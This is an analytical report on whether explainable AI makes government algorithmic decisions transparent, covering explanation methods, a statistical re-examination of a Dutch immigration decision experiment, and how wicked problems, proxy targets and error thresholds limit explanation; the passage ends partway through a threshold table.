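# Whether explainable AI makes algorithmic decisions transparent in practice, and how complex and wicked problems limit it

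## What explainable AI promises and what transparency requires

Explainable AI (XAI) is a set of methods that give people reasons for, or descriptions of, an AI system's outputs. Interest in it grew because the most accurate models are often ones that nobody can interpret. Older software for public decisions applied rules that people wrote, whereas a machine-learning model learns statistical patterns from past cases and returns a score or a probability. It may contain millions of parameters (internal numbers that training adjusts), none of which means much alone. Governments use such models in immigration, welfare, tax and child protection. In *Beyond Transparency*, the political theorist Pamuk (2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 45 percent of 142 US federal agencies had experimented with machine learning. XAI is meant to let people who work with these systems, or are affected by them, see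 how a decision was made and catch its mistakes.

Suppose an official at an immigration service opens an application for a residence permit. The file lists the applicant's country of origin, age, profession, income and reasons for coming. The software recommends refusal, with reasons attached, and the official has to confirm or overrule it. The reasons the official sees depend on the kind of explanation the developers chose. The details below are invented.

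| Kind of explanation | What stands beside the recommendation to refuse |
|---|---|
| Rule trace | Income is under the minimum for this permit and the file records no exemption, so the rule for refusal applies. |
| Feature attribution | Income added 0.30 to the refusal score and a short stay added 0.10; profession took off 0.05. |
| Counterfactual explanation | With €200 more income a month, the recommendation would have been to grant. |
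| Similar examples | Three earlier applicants with nearly the same data, all refused. |
| A language model's written reasons | A paragraph of ordinary prose on why the applicant's finances look insufficient. |

Only rule-based programs can produce a rule trace, but feature attribution also works for models without rules. It divides a prediction into a contribution from each input variable. The two best-known methods are SHAP and LIME. In SHAP, the contributions are added to the average score across all applicants to give this applicant's score. For example, an average of 0.35 with contributions of 0.30, 0.10 and −0.05 gives a score of 0.70. LIME makes many small changes to the applicant's data, records the model's output each time, fits a simple weighted sum to the results, and uses the weights as the explanation.

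A counterfactual explanation states a change to the inputs that would have reversed the result, but not how the model combined those inputs. Developers can therefore produce one without examining the model's internal workings. A single refusal can have many counterfactual explanations. For a residence permit, Pamuk's examples are having more money in the bank, having no dependents, or spending a certain number of days in the country each year. The useful ones are small changes within the applicant's power. A language model's written reasons are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the procedure does not guarantee that they match the computation behind the recommendation.

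### Explanations of a model and models that people can read

Some of these explanations are the model's own workings, and others are separate calculations about the model. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, distinguishes the two by whether users need an additional procedure to understand the patterns in the model. With an interpretable model, they need none. If the immigration service used a ten-line point score, the official could add up the points and arrive at the refusal by hand. A post-hoc explanation is produced afterwards for a model that people cannot read directly, and it is often a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one. Pamuk points out that nobody can guarantee that the surrogate is a good enough likeness, and that whoever builds it chooses which parts of the original model to represent closely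 and which loosely.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, here the refusal of this applicant, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour across all applications. The two can differ and both be true. Income decided this refusal, but length of stay may matter most across a year of decisions. An official handling one application needs a local explanation, but it is of little use to someone who wants to know whether the service treats nationalities alike.

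### From rule traces to learned models

The earliest explanations were rule traces. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infections, reasoned with if-then rules supplied by medical experts. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls its explanation method probably the first ever developed. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how it worked. During a consultation, the program kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each one, which had succeeded and why the others had failed. When it asked for a fact, such as whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY. MYCIN then printed the goal and the rule that required the fact, in English assembled from templates for the 60 building blocks of its rule language. Typing WHY again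 moved one goal up the tree, and typing HOW showed the rules behind an earlier conclusion. The trace was complete down to the data, which MYCIN took as given. A doctor who asked how it had established a laboratory finding got the reply "You said so" and the number of the question at which the doctor had entered it.

William Clancey found another limit when his group tried to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule barred tetracycline, an antibiotic, for patients under eight. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the rule exists because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. Neither fact was in the program, so MYCIN could show that the rule applied but not why it was right.

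According to the historical review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), researchers found that physicians ignored an expert system's advice unless it came with a rationale. Among 15 abilities physicians might want in a diagnostic system, explaining its decisions ranked first and never making an incorrect diagnosis ranked fourteenth. Listing the program's goals and steps did not satisfy them. In 1988, Johanna Moore and William Swartout called the belief that such a list should be enough the "recap as explanation" myth. Later systems used background medical knowledge to justify recommendations and adapted the text to what the user already knew. The review adds that many of the early systems were meant for end users but may have been more useful to developers.

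Learned models then replaced the readable rules that traces had relied on. de Bruijn, Warnier and Janssen (2022), in *The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI*, contrast expert systems, whose symbols an expert can check, with deep learning, which holds no such rules, only a collection of non-linear correlations. Because such a model has no steps to replay, researchers can only analyse it after the fact. *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020) describes the same shift and notes that people now associate the abbreviation XAI with a research programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. MYCIN's designers could accurately describe how the program worked from its record of the rules it had used, but they still lacked a justification. Developers who explain a deep-learning model start without a justification or such a description.

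### Four questions about an explanation

Transparency, as the word is used here, means that the people concerned can see how a decision came about, judge it and contest it. That is a good deal to ask of a few lines on a screen, and it helps to split it into four questions:

- Fidelity: does the explanation accurately describe what the model computed?
- Understanding: does the recipient grasp the explanation?
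- Error detection: can the recipient tell, case by case, that a recommendation is wrong?
- Justification: are there reasons why the decision is right, which someone could judge or contest?

In the permit case, each of these can get a yes while the next gets a no.

An explanation can be faithful to the model without helping the official understand it. If the model uses 60 variables, some of them combinations such as income divided by household size, weighted by region, even an exact attribution gives the official a list they cannot use. Pamuk describes this as both too much and too little information, because it includes too much technical detail but not enough of the further explanation a layperson needs to interpret it. Shortening the list makes it easier to read but somewhat less faithful to the model.

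If the explanation for a refusal is cut to one line, such as "income below the minimum", the official can understand it perfectly and still miss an error. The income figure may date from before the applicant changed jobs, or the applicant may qualify for an exemption that is not among the model's inputs. The explanation then correctly describes a calculation based on the wrong facts, and it reads exactly as it would in a sound refusal. To catch the error, the official needs other evidence, such as a recent payslip, or long experience with exemptions.

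Suppose the official has both, and reliably spots any recommendation that rests on a wrong figure or an overlooked exemption. The next applicant's data are correct and no exemption applies. The model still recommends refusal, partly because earlier applicants in the same profession tended to leave the country early. Neither the official, the applicant nor a court can determine from the attribution whether that is a good ground for refusing this person. In Pamuk's account, a justification defends an outcome by reference to a moral, political or legal standard. Pamuk's example is a child-protection model that rates a child as high-risk because of the parent's zip code or shopping habits. The parent might use that information to get the decision reversed and still have no sense that the original decision had been appropriate.

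Scholars disagree about how much justification governments owe. The legal scholars Cary Coglianese and David Lehr hold that administrative decisions do not require an intuitive link between input variables and outcome. Pamuk concedes that this may be a correct reading of existing law but argues that democratic accountability requires more. On this view, a government might have to justify the individual outcome, the decision rule, the choice of what the system optimises, the quality of its training, and its effects on society. Counterfactuals and disclosure of the model's workings mainly address the first two. Even a perfect explanation of one refusal would not show why the service wanted to predict early departure.

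The four questions do not always build on one another. An experienced official may recognise a wrong refusal without any explanation. Reasons can also persuade users without informing them about where a system fails. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* gives the example of a medical system whose makers defend it by saying that the best physicians in the country supplied the input.

### Who receives the explanation

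The answers also depend on who is reading. Classifications of readers vary, but a workable one in *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) divides them into developers, operators, validators such as auditors, and subjects, who may never use the system even though it affects their rights.

The developer wants faithful, fine-grained detail to find faults, such as the permit model relying on the date of application, and it matters little if nobody else can follow it. The official is an operator and needs a short explanation relevant to the file at hand. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, distinguishes officials who validate every output before anyone acts on it from those who monitor a system and can stop it. For the official who validates each refusal, error detection matters most, so even an accurate and clear explanation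 fails at its main task if the official can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones.

The survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) lists recourse and contesting the AI together as the needs of affected groups, but the applicant needs different information for each. The counterfactual about €200 a month is close to ideal for recourse, meaning a way to get a better result next time, but nearly useless for arguing that the refusal was wrong. Its defenders say that it strengthens people's agency, because they can plan around a bureaucracy whose demands they know. Pamuk accepts that it helps people get what they want but thinks it has serious drawbacks, because the applicant can follow or ignore the advice but cannot examine it, and the state gains influence over how the applicant lives. People may also want to know things that no attribution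 contains. In *Information That Matters* (2024), people without AI expertise asked their own questions about algorithmic systems, and the results led the researchers to consider how information about intention matters to those affected.

Auditors and regulators want formal documentation that shows whether the system as a whole complies with the law, and they may never look at this applicant's case. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) warns that such documentation can conflict with the simplicity that end users look for and the efficiency that developers want. A file with 60 attributions for each of last year's refusals would suit an auditor, but the applicant would probably prefer one honest sentence. A claim that a system is explainable therefore means little unless it specifies to whom and for what purpose.

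### The claim under test

In *Will Algorithms Blind People?*, Janssen, Hartog and colleagues (2020) used an experiment on Dutch immigration decisions to study transparency, which they measured by the number of incorrect decisions. They concluded that XAI "will not result in transparency per se". They suspected three obstacles: governments face complex and wicked problems, the algorithm does not take some context into account, and people find it hard to detect mistakes in the input data. A wicked problem has ambiguous facts and no agreed standard for a good solution.

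## The immigration experiment that prompted the doubt

The Dutch Immigration and Naturalisation Service has run an automated decision system since 2010. The system uses business rules, which are if-then rules that people write so that a computer can apply legislation. Several Dutch municipalities use them too, and by 2020 some of these organisations were considering whether to switch to machine learning. Janssen and colleagues wanted to know how either kind of system affects the person who makes the final decision. They chose asylum requests and residence permits because these decisions are sensitive and often need human judgement, and because a lot of information about the service's procedures is public.

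Each participant read the applicable legislation and then decided 30 cases, with only two options, grant or refuse. The files held much the same details as the invented permit application, along with religion and political convictions. The researchers compared three kinds of support:

- With no algorithm, participants had the case information and an explanation of how to decide.
- With business rules, they also got a recommendation, and could look up the rules and input data behind it.
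- With machine learning, they got a recommendation and a figure for its certainty. To check it, they had to work through the case themselves.

The researchers made half of the recommendations wrong, in equal numbers for rules and machine learning. Some cases contained exceptions missing from the rules, or ambiguous wording that the rules could not interpret. Some rules did not suit the context. The machine-learning model had been trained partly on skewed data and could not separate cases that differed only subtly. The researchers also deliberately entered wrong input data, with errors ranging from obvious to complex, and left some relevant facts out of the algorithm. Participants did not know how often the advice would be right and got no feedback during the experiment.

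The business rules were an interpretable model, and participants who looked them up saw something close to MYCIN's rule trace. The learned model's recommendations came with a certainty but no explanation. No participant saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual or any other post-hoc explanation, although most current XAI work is about explaining learned models. The conclusion about XAI therefore rests on comparing readable rules with an unexplained recommendation.

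### The scores

The table gives the average number of correct decisions out of 30.

| | No algorithm | Machine learning | Business rules | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 21.20 | 23.13 | 24.33 | 22.89 |
| Experienced | 25.20 | 26.17 | 27.27 | 26.21 |
| All | 23.20 | 24.65 | 25.80 | 24.55 |

Janssen and colleagues had predicted that algorithms would help, that the type of algorithm would matter, that transparent algorithms would help more, and that experienced people would do better. They regarded all four predictions as confirmed. They thought the rules helped more because participants could follow the reasoning and so spot mistakes more easily. But participants given the rules still got about four cases in 30 wrong, which is the main basis for the conclusion that explainability does not produce transparency by itself. Janssen and colleagues advised that organisations with rule-based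 systems should be reluctant to move to machine learning, and that more than one person should look at each decision.

The paper's title asks whether algorithms will blind people, and in this experiment they mostly did not. A participant who followed every recommendation would have scored 15, and the lowest group average with any algorithm was 23.13. With rules, the average participant made 4.2 mistakes. Even if all of these came from accepting wrong recommendations, participants accepted at most 28 percent of the 15 wrong recommendations on average. The equivalent upper limit for machine learning is 36 percent. When participants are also grouped by experience, the limit ranges from 18 percent for experienced participants with rules to 46 percent for inexperienced participants with machine learning.

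It is also odd that the advice helped at all. On a yes-or-no question, a recommendation that is right half the time is generally no more useful than a coin toss, yet scores rose by 1.45 cases with machine learning and 2.60 with rules. Perhaps the recommendations were right mainly on the hard cases and wrong on the easy ones. The certainty figure may also have been lower where the model was wrong. A simpler possible explanation for the rules is that the screen worked as a checklist. It set out the legal conditions next to the relevant data, which would help someone decide even with the recommendation hidden. A fourth group, with the rules on screen but no recommendation, would have shown how much of the gain came from the checklist.

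### Reworking the statistics

To check whether the differences could be due to chance, Janssen and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by an estimate of chance variation to give a ratio called F. They reported F values of 421 for experience and 86 for the type of support, which are very large for differences of one to three cases. The recalculations below were made for this report from the published means and variances.

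The printed values come from dividing by the wrong quantity, the mean square for the interaction (1.18), which measures how far the effect of one factor depends on the other. A design like this usually uses the within-group mean square (8.33), which measures how much people in the same group differ. LibreTexts' *Random Effects in Factorial and Nested Designs* explains when each is correct. The interaction mean square is the right divisor when both factors are random, meaning that their levels are a sample from a larger set, as if the researchers had drawn three algorithms from a large pool. The within-group mean square is right when the study is meant to compare those specific levels, as it is here.

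| Source of variation | Mean square | Printed F | Recalculated F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | 496.67 | 421.42 | 59.6 |
| Type of support | 101.85 | 86.42 | 12.2 |
| Interaction of the two | 1.18 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Within groups | 8.33 | | |

Both main effects remain significant, and the evidence for them gets stronger. The printed p-values of 0.002 and 0.011 are based on an estimate of chance variation with only two degrees of freedom (roughly, two independent pieces of information). The within-group estimate has 174 degrees of freedom, and with it both p-values fall far below 0.001.

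There is no sign in the data that experienced people get more out of readable rules than inexperienced people do. Rules beat machine learning by 1.20 cases among inexperienced participants and by 1.10 among experienced ones, so the advantages of rules and experience add up. But experienced participants with rules were already averaging 27 out of 30, which left little room for a larger gain, so the experiment does not rule out such an effect. A reader could easily infer one from the paper's abstract, according to which explainable AI "combined with experience" helps people detect incorrect suggestions.

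The argument about explainability depends on the comparison between rules and machine learning, where the evidence is weak. The difference is 1.15 cases, with a t value of about 2.2, which would be significant at the 5 percent level if it were the only comparison. But three conditions make three pairs, and each extra comparison adds another chance of a false positive, as OnlineStatBook's *All Pairwise Comparisons Among Means* explains. Tukey's test corrects for this by raising the threshold. The statistic for rules against machine learning is 3.09, just below the threshold, which lies between 3.31 and 3.36 according to a table from the University of Washington. Both kinds of algorithm still did significantly better than no algorithm, with statistics of 3.89 for machine learning and 6.98 for rules.

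The difference narrowly missed significance, but this means little because Tukey's test pools the variance of all the groups, which OnlineStatBook warns can cause problems when the variances are unequal. In this experiment, scores varied about twice as much among inexperienced people with no algorithm (a variance of 14.92) as in most of the other groups. Using only the variances of the two algorithm conditions raises the statistic to 3.47, which makes the difference just significant. Readable rules probably did help a little more than an unexplained recommendation, but the experiment is weak evidence for it.

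The answer also depends on who saw which condition, and the paper's description is hard to follow. According to the paper, each participant decided 30 cases, and the kind of support changed from case to case. But then nobody would have decided all 30 with rules alone, so nobody could have scored 27 out of 30 that way. The table of the setup lists 30 people in each of six groups, or 180 in total, while the text on recruitment could mean that 60 people each went through all three conditions. In that case, each person would have made 90 decisions in the reported 20 to 75 minutes, or one every 13 to 50 seconds. With 30 decisions, they would have had 40 to 150 seconds for each.

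If there were only 60 people, their scores in the three conditions are not independent, and the analysis should compare each person's own scores across conditions. A correlation of about 0.16 between the same person's scores would then be enough for the difference between rules and machine learning to exceed Tukey's threshold. The effect of experience would still hold, with an F value of about 20 even in the worst case, where each person's three scores are perfectly correlated.

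### What else differed between rules and machine learning

Even if the small advantage of the rules is real, it may not come from their readability. Only the participants with machine learning saw a certainty figure, which might have reassured them when it should not have. Participants with rules could look up the input data behind the recommendation, which is useful for catching errors in that data whether or not they understand the rules.

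The mistakes also differed in kind. Someone who has just read the legislation may easily catch a rule that overlooks an exception, but have more trouble noticing when a learned model confuses two similar cases. The researchers matched the number of wrong recommendations but did not report matching how hard they were to catch.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a cleaner test, which kept the recommendations identical and changed only what people saw of the model. The study had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices and found that showing them the model's inner workings made them worse at correcting its sizable mistakes. The participants were lay people doing a different task, so the study does not refute the Dutch result, but it does make readability a less obvious explanation for it.

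### Who took part

Janssen and colleagues could not find enough decision makers at the immigration service, so they mainly recruited students from master's programmes oriented towards government work. Most were between 22 and 30 years old. A few civil servants from a large administrative organisation also took part. The researchers saw no reason to think that the civil servants' results differed from the students', but had too few civil servants to show this statistically.

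The researchers classed students as "experienced" if they had applied for a residence permit for the Netherlands, and put international students in this group because they had needed a visa. About a quarter of the students said they had worked in public administration, but this did not count as experience. The largest effect in the study, a gap of 3.3 cases, is therefore between people who had applied and people who had not. It suggests that applicants learn things about the rules that help them judge other people's applications, but it is weak evidence about officials who have handled such cases for ten years. The researchers also could not assign experience at random, so other differences between international and Dutch students may have contributed to the gap.

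Two studies of police work give reason to doubt that the finding applies to professionals. In *‘Just like I thought’* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock system that predicted where offenders would flee. The officers trusted and followed its advice when it matched their professional judgement, and explanations had no effect on their trust. Officers who work this way will catch errors only where their own intuition is right. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), retired police officers and lay people used a predictive policing system with explanations in text, images or both. Explanations that combined text and images raised the officers' trust without improving their decisions.

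Some participants dropped out, several because the experiment took too long and others because they disliked having to grant or refuse with no option to investigate further. Officials with doubts about a file can usually ask for another document, which is how many errors come to light. The researchers kept recruiting until they had enough participants, so the final sample probably overrepresents patient people.

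### Transparency as a count of wrong decisions

Janssen and colleagues used wrong decisions as their measure of transparency, but later in the paper they list transparency among the things they did not look at, along with trust, fairness and accountability. The later statement is more accurate, because nobody asked participants whether they understood a recommendation, could explain it to the applicant or could say why it was justified. A participant might understand a rule completely and still apply the law wrongly, or might reach the right decision by luck.

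The count also mixes two abilities, catching wrong recommendations and accepting correct ones, so it doesn't cleanly measure error detection. A participant who scores 26 might have accepted all 15 correct recommendations and caught 11 of the 15 wrong ones, or might have caught 13 wrong ones and rejected two correct ones. The first participant relied too much on the algorithm, while the second erred equally in both directions. Janssen and colleagues write that people identified more mistakes with rules than with machine learning, but they infer this from the total scores, and their tables don't report accuracy separately for the cases with wrong advice. They also write that a small portion of participants decided every case correctly and that no one detected all of the algorithms' mistakes, which can both be true only if the perfect scores came from people who had no algorithm.

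The high share of wrong advice in the immigration experiment probably made errors easier to detect than they would be in an office, because people tend to overlook what they rarely encounter. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), a field experiment, data labellers missed fewer targets as targets became more common. In one condition where targets made up 10 percent of the items, they missed more than half of the targets. Labelling differs from judging advice, but if the same tendency applies, officials whose system errs once in 20 cases would catch a smaller share of its errors than the students did.

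The immigration experiment gives some support to the recommendation to have several people look at each decision. No case had mostly incorrect decisions, so a majority vote among the participants would have been right nearly every time. Pooling judgements also reduced errors in the labelling experiment, except in conditions where more than half of the individual judgements were wrong. A second reader may therefore help least with rare errors, because most readers miss them.

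### The three suspected obstacles

Janssen and colleagues suspected three obstacles and had planted two of them, missing context and input errors, in the experiment. But they did not report how often participants missed a wrong input compared with, for example, a badly chosen rule. The remaining mistakes could have come mostly from input errors, mostly from unusual exceptions, or from fatigue after an hour of forced choices. Sorting the existing answers by type of planted error would have done much to show which.

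The experiment could not test wickedness. To score decisions as correct or incorrect, the researchers needed cases with a correct answer, so they used only cases in which the decision was not contested. Some descriptions were ambiguous, which is one part of what makes a problem wicked, but the other part is disagreement about what a good decision would be. The researchers had excluded such disagreement, so it cannot explain the four or five mistakes per participant. Janssen later returned to the subject with de Bruijn and another researcher. They name immigration, along with abortion, as an issue on which the public holds opposing opinions. They argue from three illustrative cases of government algorithms and present no new experiment, so the link between wickedness and failed explanations remains theoretical.

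## Wicked problems and what they imply for explanation

The idea of a wicked problem comes from city planning. Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two professors at Berkeley, set it out in the 1973 article *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*. They argued against planners who wanted to treat social policy like engineering, by defining the problem, listing the possible solutions and computing the best one. That works for "tame" problems such as chess, where everyone agrees on the rules and on what counts as winning. But Rittel and Webber thought that nearly all public policy problems were "wicked", by which they meant tricky or stubborn, not immoral.

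Their definition has ten parts, which Hoppe and Turnbull, in *The politicality of problem structuring*, list in full. Four of them matter most for explanation. Take a city that believes it is losing money to welfare fraud:

- A wicked problem has no definitive formulation. The city may have a problem with dishonest claimants, with forms that honest people fill in wrongly, or with benefits so low that people hide small earnings to get by. Each description points to a different remedy.
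- Solutions are better or worse, but not true or false. Surprise home visits might recover money and also frighten people out of claiming what they are owed. No calculation can prove that this is the correct policy.
- There is no final test of a solution. Recorded fraud may fall after a year of visits, but debts and distrust of the authorities may take much longer to appear.
- Every wicked problem is essentially unique. Home visits may have worked in another city with other claimants and other rules. This is awkward for machine learning, which relies on new cases resembling old ones.

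### Complex problems and wicked ones

A problem can be very hard without being wicked. Reading a medical scan may involve thousands of details that interact in ways no radiologist could write down. But doctor and patient both want an accurate diagnosis, and later tests will often show whether they got one. Diane Coyle, a professor of public policy at Cambridge, gives this example in Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, along with bank fraud, which the bank and its customers both want to prevent. But in most areas of public policy, she sees several interests that overlap and sometimes compete.

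The Australia and New Zealand School of Government's *Beyond wickedness in policy problems* (2026) summarises a framework proposed by Claudio Lazo, Andrea Kerstens and Angela Greco that separates two sources of difficulty, system complexity and stakeholder divergence. System complexity means many interacting parts and feedback loops. Stakeholder divergence means that the people involved differ in their values, knowledge and power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, allocating hospital resources was complex and required modelling, but there was little dispute about the goal. Rules on remote work involved a simpler system but more disagreement. Limiting the pandemic's effect on mental health was difficult in both ways.

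A merely complex problem has a right answer, even if people only learn it later. Researchers can therefore count how often people with an explanation get the answer right, as in the immigration experiment, and try a better explanation if the count is low. They may not be able to do this with a wicked problem, because people who have all the facts still disagree about the answer.

### Degrees of wickedness

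The concept has many critics. In *The wicked, wicked problems*, the philosophers Arrhenius and Roussos argue that the ten criteria are so vague that either all societal problems are wicked or almost none are, depending on how broadly the criteria are read. They also think that Rittel and Webber dismissed social science too early. Economists such as Esther Duflo and Abhijit Banerjee have since used field experiments to study how to reduce poverty. A city could likewise test whether home visits reduce fraud, and whether a simpler form reduces it more.

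Evidence of this kind can settle some questions of fact, but it may not end the dispute. *Wicked tendencies in policy problems* (2017) examines climate change, genetically modified foods and hydraulic fracturing, where scientific knowledge is central to the debate, and concludes that more information alone is unlikely to resolve such problems. Explaining a model's output also adds information, which may help people who are unsure of the facts but is less useful when people have different goals.

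John Alford and Brian Head proposed treating wickedness as a matter of degree. Their nine-cell grid, as described in ANZSOG's *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2021), classifies problems along two dimensions. The first is whether decision-makers know both the problem and its solution, only the problem, or neither. The second is whether the people involved share knowledge and interests, hold scattered knowledge but broadly agree, or are divided in both respects. Tame and wicked problems occupy opposite corners. Alford and Head worry that an all-or-nothing label makes people choose between transforming everything and giving up, when a small intervention might help.

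Nick Turnbull and Robert Hoppe go further and reject the term. In *Problematizing 'wickedness'* (2018), they attribute the difficulty to the distance, mainly political, between the people inquiring into a problem. Hoppe sorts problems by how certain the relevant knowledge is and how far people agree on norms, so a problem may be unsettled in one respect, both or neither. A problem can move between these types as knowledge or power shifts. Turnbull and Hoppe warn that governments may present a problem as well structured when other groups in society still dispute it, which hides the disagreement without resolving it.

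On this account, it is too crude to call immigration or welfare wicked as a whole. A refusal can depend on a factual question, such as whether an applicant earned €1,900 in March, and on a question with no answer that everybody accepts, such as whether a country should demand a minimum income. An explanation may help an official check the income without helping anyone defend the minimum.

### Seven challenges for explainable AI

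Wickedness is central to the doubts that de Bruijn and colleagues raise about XAI in government. They define XAI by its audience, as the extent to which AI outcomes are insightful for the general public, and list seven challenges. These can be grouped by the four questions about an explanation:

| Question affected | Challenge | What goes wrong | Does it depend on disputed values? |
|---|---|---|---|
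| Fidelity | Changing data and decisions | The algorithm learns from new data, so an explanation can soon be out of date. | No |
| Fidelity | Interference between algorithms | Data pass through many sources and algorithms that affect one another. | No |
| Fidelity | Causality | The system may not use the causal relationship given in the explanation. | No |
| Fidelity and understanding | Contested explanations | Whoever translates the model for the public makes disputable choices, which may reflect political preferences. | Partly |
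| Understanding | Lack of expertise | Most people cannot follow the explanation or judge whether the decision is fair. | Mostly not |
| Understanding and justification | Dependence on context | Outcomes differ between individuals, and people dispute which differences justify different treatment. | Partly |
| Justification and error detection | Wicked problems | The problem has several possible answers, and the algorithm gives one. | Yes |

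Only one of the seven difficulties is about wickedness itself. Most of the others would also affect an uncontroversial system, such as one that predicts which water pipes will burst. They come from complexity, and better engineering or administration can reduce them. For example, an agency can keep a record of each version of its model, and de Bruijn and colleagues themselves suggest regular audits to check that the algorithm in use is the one the agency has explained.

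They also argue that an agency can explain an individual case but not the overall effect of many decisions. That seems too strong, since a table of refusal rates by nationality would reveal one important overall effect without explaining any single refusal. Because the list is mainly about the public, it has little on whether an official can spot a wrong recommendation. The closest point is that professionals have tacit knowledge of a situation which an algorithm cannot take into account.

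The same paper contains a grid for predicting how people will receive an explanation. Its two dimensions are the impact of the decision and politicisation, meaning the level of possible conflict over the decision.

| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Little politicised | People take little interest, and simple rules may be enough. | People accept outcomes more easily, but a refusal gives them a reason to politicise the issue. |
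| Highly politicised | People are suspicious even of minor decisions, which may come to seem important. | Explanations generate conflict, and people are likely to distrust them. |

A decision's position on the grid can change. Someone who gets a residence permit will rarely complain about the algorithm, whereas someone who is refused may argue that the whole system is broken. De Bruijn and colleagues place all three of their cases (Dutch fraud detection, British visa applications and American reoffending scores) in the politicised, high-impact corner. They propose largely institutional remedies, such as negotiating an algorithm's design with the people it affects.

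The prediction is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The three cases were chosen because each illustrated a failure to explain AI-based decisions, so they cannot show how often explanations succeed on divisive issues. The grid also predicts trust, which is a poor measure of an explanation's quality. For example, residents may trust a fraud system less after an explanation accurately shows them that it singles out poor neighbourhoods, even though the explanation was a good one.

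### Is it impossible to explain something ambiguous?

*The perils and pitfalls of explainable AI* ends its discussion of wicked problems with a strong claim: "Per definition, it is impossible to explain something ambiguous." If this were true, no improvement in XAI could help with a wicked problem. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, an opinion piece in Communications of the ACM, repeats the argument in a weaker form, saying only that something unclear is difficult to explain, especially for those who treat explainability as strictly technical.

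Taken literally, the strong claim is false. The phrase "old men and women" is ambiguous, yet anyone can explain that "old" may describe only the men or both groups. de Bruijn and colleagues probably mean that when a problem has no single right definition, no single explanation of it can be the right one. That is reasonable, but an explanation of a model's output is not an explanation of the social problem. A model that returns a fraud score of 0.70 has carried out a definite calculation, as has a model that predicts burst pipes. Whether an explanation describes that calculation accurately is a question of fact, so an explanation can be faithful to the model even when the problem is wicked. Different methods sometimes give conflicting attributions for the same score, but this can happen on uncontested problems too.

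It need not prevent understanding either. A claimant can understand that irregular income raised the score and still be outraged that the city counts it.

Errors are harder to detect when people disagree about the standard that defines them. Suppose a family did not report regular gifts of money from a grandmother. If officials disagree about whether that is fraud, they also disagree about whether the model was wrong to flag the family. Two officials could read the same flawless explanation and reach opposite decisions, and nobody could prove either of them wrong. Some errors can still be detected. If the model flagged the family for owning a car that they had sold two years earlier, the flag is based on false information, whatever anyone thinks about the gifts.

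Wicked problems affect justification most, because when people dispute the goal of a calculation, nobody can defend that goal by pointing to an agreed standard. Officials can still give reasons and claimants can still contest them, which is how courts and parliaments normally deal with disagreement. But wicked problems rule out a justification that everyone involved would accept, and XAI cannot produce one by describing the model in more detail.

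### Choosing what to predict

People make many of the disputed choices in a learned model before it produces any scores, including the choice of which outcome to predict. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) studies predictive optimisation, the use of machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. According to the paper, officials who write a rule have to argue about what belongs in it, and others can attack the result as subjective. Predictive optimisation is appealing because the policy is whatever predicts the outcome most accurately, which "seems to remove politics from policymaking".

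A model that predicts what a fraud investigation would find comes close to this definition. Suppose the city wants to find fraud, meaning deliberate deception. Its records show which investigations ended with an order to repay money, but not who meant to deceive, so the developers train the model to predict repayment orders. A claimant who misread the form then counts the same as one who lied.

The records also lack outcomes for households that nobody investigated. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) describes this as a common difficulty, because people often observe outcomes only under the decision that was made. If investigators concentrated on a few districts, the model may learn where they went as well as who broke the rules. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) reports a similar concern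 in child welfare, where screening algorithms may simply be flagging families who have more contact with social services. A standard accuracy test will not reveal the problem if it uses the same substitute outcome as the training.

This kind of substitution is widespread. Wang and colleagues compare what eight systems are meant to predict with what they actually predict. A child-protection tool in Allegheny County is meant to predict maltreatment, but it predicts foster care placement or several referrals within two years. A health system meant to identify medical risk predicts healthcare costs, which are a poor measure of need when some people have less access to care.

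Suppose the official sees that irregular income added 0.40 to a household's score. This may explain exactly why the model predicts a repayment order, but the official is likely to read it as evidence of fraud, and nothing in the attribution corrects that reading. Researchers can investigate part of this mismatch between repayment orders and fraud without measuring fraud directly. The method in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, for instance, needs only observable outcomes. But no test can determine whether the city should pursue honest mistakes as if they were fraud.

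### Choosing which mistakes to accept

Even a perfect target would leave the city with a decision about how high a score should trigger an investigation. Assume that the scores are accurate probabilities, so that 70 out of 100 households with a score of 0.70 have committed fraud. Let *M* be the harm of missing a fraud and *A* the harm of accusing an innocent household. If the probability of fraud is *p*, leaving the household alone has an expected harm of *p* × *M*, and investigating has an expected harm of (1 − *p*) × *A*. Investigating does less harm when

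*p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which depends only on how bad the city considers each mistake. The table gives invented figures for 10,000 households, 300 of which have committed fraud.

| View of the two mistakes | Threshold | Households investigated | Innocent households among them | Frauds missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a fraud is four times as bad | 0.2 | 450 | 255 | 105 |
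| Both are equally bad | 0.5 | 150 | 45 | 195 |
| Accusing an innocent household is nine times as bad | 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 281 |

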